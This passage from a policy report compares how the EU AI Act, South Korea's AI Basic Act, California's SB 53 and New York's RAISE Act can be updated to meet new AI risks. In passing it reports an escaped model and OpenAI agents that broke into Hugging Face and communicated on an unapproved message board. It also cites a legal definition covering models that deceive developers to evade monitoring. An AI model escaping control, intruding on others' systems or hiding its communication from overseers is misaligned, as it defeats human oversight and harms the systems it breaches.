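The open definition of systemic risk has not settled whether the Act applies to these incidents. Loss of control is clearly a systemic risk, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act starts to apply when a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That reading seems strained, because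 nobody has put the escaped model on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. A broader list of risks would not settle whether the Act covers models still in testing.

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its powers to update the Act. On July 27, the official text still had the original threshold of 10²⁵.

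### The digital omnibus

The main changes to the AI Act so far have come through ordinary legislation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the rules on high-risk uses were due to apply.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed those rules by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, or by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This was a real problem, but the delay also leaves people without the Act's protections when, for example, an employer uses AI to reject their job applications.

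The postponement may have suspended one of the Act's update powers, the Commission's power under Article 7 to add high-risk uses. Article 7 is in the same part of the Act as the delayed rules, and the new dates apply to the whole part. On a literal reading, the Commission can't use this power until December 2027, although another article gives it the power from 2024.

The omnibus also gave the Commission a new power to loosen the Act. By August 2, 2027, it must adopt delegated acts specifying where companies can skip some of the high-risk requirements because product safety law already gives equivalent protection. These acts must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission has no deadline for updating the computing threshold.

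Other amendments made the law stricter. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers providers of systems not designed for this if such output is foreseeable and the providers lack adequate safeguards. In January, the Commission had opened an investigation into such images made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, but it used a different law because the AI Act had no such ban. The Commission also had no power to add one by delegated act. Legislators added the ban within a year partly because they could include it in the omnibus, which was already in progress, much as the US Congress used a spending bill to cover synthetic nicotine.

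The AI Office also gained sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can inspect business premises, copy records and question staff. Oversight of systems helps with agents, which rules on models alone can miss. The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

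### Staff and independence

Before enforcement began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Britain's institute had more than twice that many employees and no rules to enforce. The Office can also call on the scientific panel and has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. The omnibus entitles it to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process.

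The Commission has interests in AI besides safety. It runs programmes to increase the use of AI in Europe, and the AI Act aims both to promote trustworthy AI and to protect people. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the AI Office wanted to recall a leading American model, the commissioners would have to weigh the safety case against a possible trade dispute. There is no clear evidence that such concerns have softened enforcement so far, but an outsider could not easily tell whether a delay was due to caution, a lack of staff or diplomacy.

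A separate agency could be better protected from this pressure, and the Commission must report by August 2029, and again by August 2031, on whether the EU needs one. But under the treaty, the legislature can delegate the power to amend a law only to the Commission. Since the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, EU courts have also limited agencies' discretion. An agency might therefore take over investigations, but the delegated power to change the thresholds would have to stay with the Commission.

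## South Korea, California and New York, where the law schedules its own review

The European Union lets its executive amend parts of the AI Act, subject to a veto. South Korea, California and New York have chosen other ways to keep an AI law up to date. South Korea's president can extend the law by decree. In California, a state department must recommend new definitions every year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. In New York, a financial regulator can write rules. In January 2027, California's first recommendations are due, New York's law takes effect and South Korea's pause on fines could end.

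### South Korea's institute

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The act's general purpose is to protect people's rights and strengthen national competitiveness. The AI safety institute has the narrower purpose of protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and maintaining trust in AI.

*The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary of the law by Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, lists the institute's functions, which are to analyse risks, research safety policy, study methods of evaluation, develop safety technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and support the safe operation of AI systems. The list doesn't specify particular dangers, so the institute could study escaped agents or manipulative chatbots without an amendment. The Korea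 AI Safety Institute already interprets its job broadly. The tasks on its *AI Safety Policy* page include assessing AI's effects on employment and the environment, and advising companies on how to comply with foreign regulations.

The act gives the institute little protection. The science minister "may" establish it, and the government "may" fund it, so a later minister could probably let it decline without asking the National Assembly. The institute also has no power over companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the science ministry is the body that can inspect a business, demand its data and order it to correct a violation.

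### What the president can change by decree

The act lists ten areas in which AI counts as "high-impact", including health care, hiring and lending, and a presidential decree can add more. A decree also sets the amount of computation above which a developer must assess and reduce a model's risks and send the results to the minister.

The present decree sets that threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the model must also use the most advanced technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no model in the world met all these conditions. The government also knew of no high-impact service in the country, because it took the term to mean fully automated systems. The law's strictest duties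 therefore applied to almost nobody at first, though its reach could grow quickly.

The ministry has also promised at least a year without investigations or fines, except in cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The exceptions make that description slightly too strong, but the pause does weaken the institute. If the institute's tests found that a popular medical chatbot recommended dangerous doses, the ministry would normally offer the company advice. It would investigate only after someone had been seriously hurt, although the tests are most useful before then.

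Even after the pause, companies will have little to fear from a fine. The maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the tests for whether a foreign company must appoint a local representative. The ministry's power to order changes matters more, but the penalty for ignoring an order is the same fine.

### South Korea's first year

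In the first year, the government showed that it can change a decree quickly. The ministry published a proposed amendment on May 21, 2026, and planned for it to take effect on July 21, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. The government approved it on July 14. But MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes to public procurement, support for start-ups and help for groups who find AI hard to use, and does not mention a new high-impact area.

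In December 2025, before the act took effect, the National Assembly passed a first amendment to it that was also mostly about promotion. The amendment gave a legal basis to a national AI research institute and to the new name of the presidential committee on AI, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025).

Legislators have since tried to widen the safety rules themselves. They introduced nine more amendment bills between June 22 and August 3, 2026 (Ahn, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would add AI that assigns and manages workers to the high-impact list. The president could probably make that last change by decree, but a legislator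 who wants it has to introduce a bill.

The government seems more interested in clarifying the list than in extending it. By September it had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The ministry expects many more and plans to publish new guidelines by mid-2027. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said South Korea was in no position to slow AI development.

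In November the presidential committee adopted principles for future AI laws. Under these principles, ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and respond quickly once a danger to life or basic rights becomes real, according to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*. There was some need for order because legislators had introduced 477 AI-related bills since the current Assembly opened in 2024.

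### California's closed list

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as the one in the FRONTIER Act, which was drafted a year later. Both set the same minimum levels of harm and use similar closed lists. The law's list covers help with weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes committed without human oversight. No state official can add to it.

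Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. They normally have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Members of the public can report incidents too. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These summaries could alert the state to an unreleased model, though the developers write them.

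California's reporting duty has a gap that the FRONTIER Act avoids. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they damaged computer security but injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could argue that this part applied because OpenAI's agents communicated on an unapproved message board, but a developer that wanted to stay silent could argue that it didn't.

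The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so the public will learn little from the reports themselves. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information.

### The yearly recommendation

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider new evidence, similar thresholds elsewhere, and whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it. It then sends recommendations to the legislature, which can adopt, change or ignore them.

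The duty covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law applies to. The drafters scheduled a review of the computing threshold, which everyone expected to become outdated, but not of the list of catastrophic risks. The department doesn't have to consider whether that list has become too short, or whether "critical safety incident" should include an escape that hurts nobody. It could offer such advice anyway, but a busy department is more likely to review only what the statute requires.

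However, the law lets outsiders check a company's conduct against its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows how SB 53 can reach risks that the legislature didn't list. If a company voluntarily includes another danger in its framework, the public can hold it to that commitment, which also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

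SB 53 also promotes AI research. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, describes a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing platform for this research. The legislature gave this work to a separate group, so the officials who receive incident reports have no stake in the platform's success.

### New York's office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes and reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise adopted much of California's text but kept some of New York's stricter provisions. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as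 Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in creating a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will enforce the law, write rules and charge developers fees to pay for its work, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Large developers must register and must report any safety incident within 72 hours. Unlike California's emergency office, the new office will mainly oversee AI developers, and its income won't depend entirely on each year's budget.

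Some of the work of AI safety is familiar to a financial regulator, although it may seem an odd place to put it. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. It knows how to handle confidential reports, collect fees from the firms it supervises, and question a company that claims to have its risks under control. It also wrote rules for a new technology in 2015, when it created a licence for virtual currency businesses, and several companies left the state rather than apply. Leaving would be harder for an AI developer that wants customers in New York, but the department has dealt with companies that object to its rules before.

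The department has much less experience of judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so it will need to hire specialists or rely on tests by others. Staff shortages have also slowed its bank examinations, according to the department's own review after Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The department also has a legal duty to foster the growth of New York's financial industry. This creates less of a conflict for AI than the Atomic Energy Commission's duty did for reactors, because the department isn't responsible for promoting AI developers. But banks that want to use new models may press it to be lenient.

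New York's courts limit the rulemaking power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's broad indoor smoking ban because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The court used the same reasoning in 2014 to strike down New York City's limit on large sugary drinks. Courts would probably uphold a rule specifying what an incident report must contain, but almost certainly not one letting the office block a model's release. A rule adding a new kind of catastrophic risk would be doubtful if it contradicted the statute's definition.

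### Decree, recommendation and rulemaking compared

The three methods differ most in who makes the final decision.

| | South Korea | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Presidential decree | Recommendation to the legislature | Agency rule |
| Who decides | The president and cabinet | The legislature and governor | An appointed financial regulator |
| What can change | High-impact areas and the computing threshold | Anything, though the yearly advice covers three definitions | Details within the statute |
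| Likely time | 2 to 5 months | About a year, or up to two if legislators wait for advice | 6 to 12 months |
| Rank by speed | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank by democratic control | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The Korean estimate comes from two decrees. The 2026 amendment took effect two months after it was proposed, and the original decree took effect about four and a half months after its September 2025 draft. More than 70 rounds of consultation preceded that draft, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

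New York's office hasn't written any AI rules yet, so the best guide to how long they might take is the department's cybersecurity rule. The department proposed that rule in 2016, and it took effect about six months later, in 2017. The department proposed a major revision in 2022 and adopted it about a year later, in 2023. State law normally requires 60 days for public comment but allows a faster procedure in emergencies.

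In California, SB 53 took effect almost exactly a year after it was introduced. If a new type of model appeared in February 2027 and legislators waited for the department's next report, an ordinary bill responding to it might not take effect until January 2029. Legislators can act sooner without a recommendation, and a bill with two-thirds support in both houses can take effect immediately.

California clearly ranks first for democratic control, because elected legislators vote on every change. The other two are close. South Korea's president is elected and New York's regulator is appointed, but a Korean decree can extend the law into a whole new area of life, whereas New York's judges let the regulator fill in only details. Neither of these two systems gives legislators the veto that the European Parliament has over the Commission's delegated acts.

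None of the three has yet shown that its method can deal with a new danger. New York's law has not taken effect, California's first recommendations aren't due until January, and South Korea has used its decree for other purposes. The Korean case suggests that speed matters less than one might think. The government could have proposed a new high-impact area at any time in 2026, but the ministry that drafts the decree also wants the industry to grow, and the law doesn't require it to consider whether the list is complete. California's method is slower, but it at least requires an annual review.

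### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, a risk that South Korea's law does not face. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to amend a large budget bill by removing a ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and requesting a proposal for a federal law to replace many of them. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act later that month.

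An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It could argue, for example, that the law burdens trade between states or forces companies to publish statements against their will. Disclosure duties like those in SB 53 are easier to defend against the trade argument than a ban on selling a model would be, because the company can still sell. The forced-publication argument is the more serious one for laws that work mainly by requiring companies to publish information.

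Congress has not passed a replacement. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state duties on the same subjects, while Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. California prepared for a federal law in SB 53, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A developer could then file one report instead of two, and California would not have to repeal anything.
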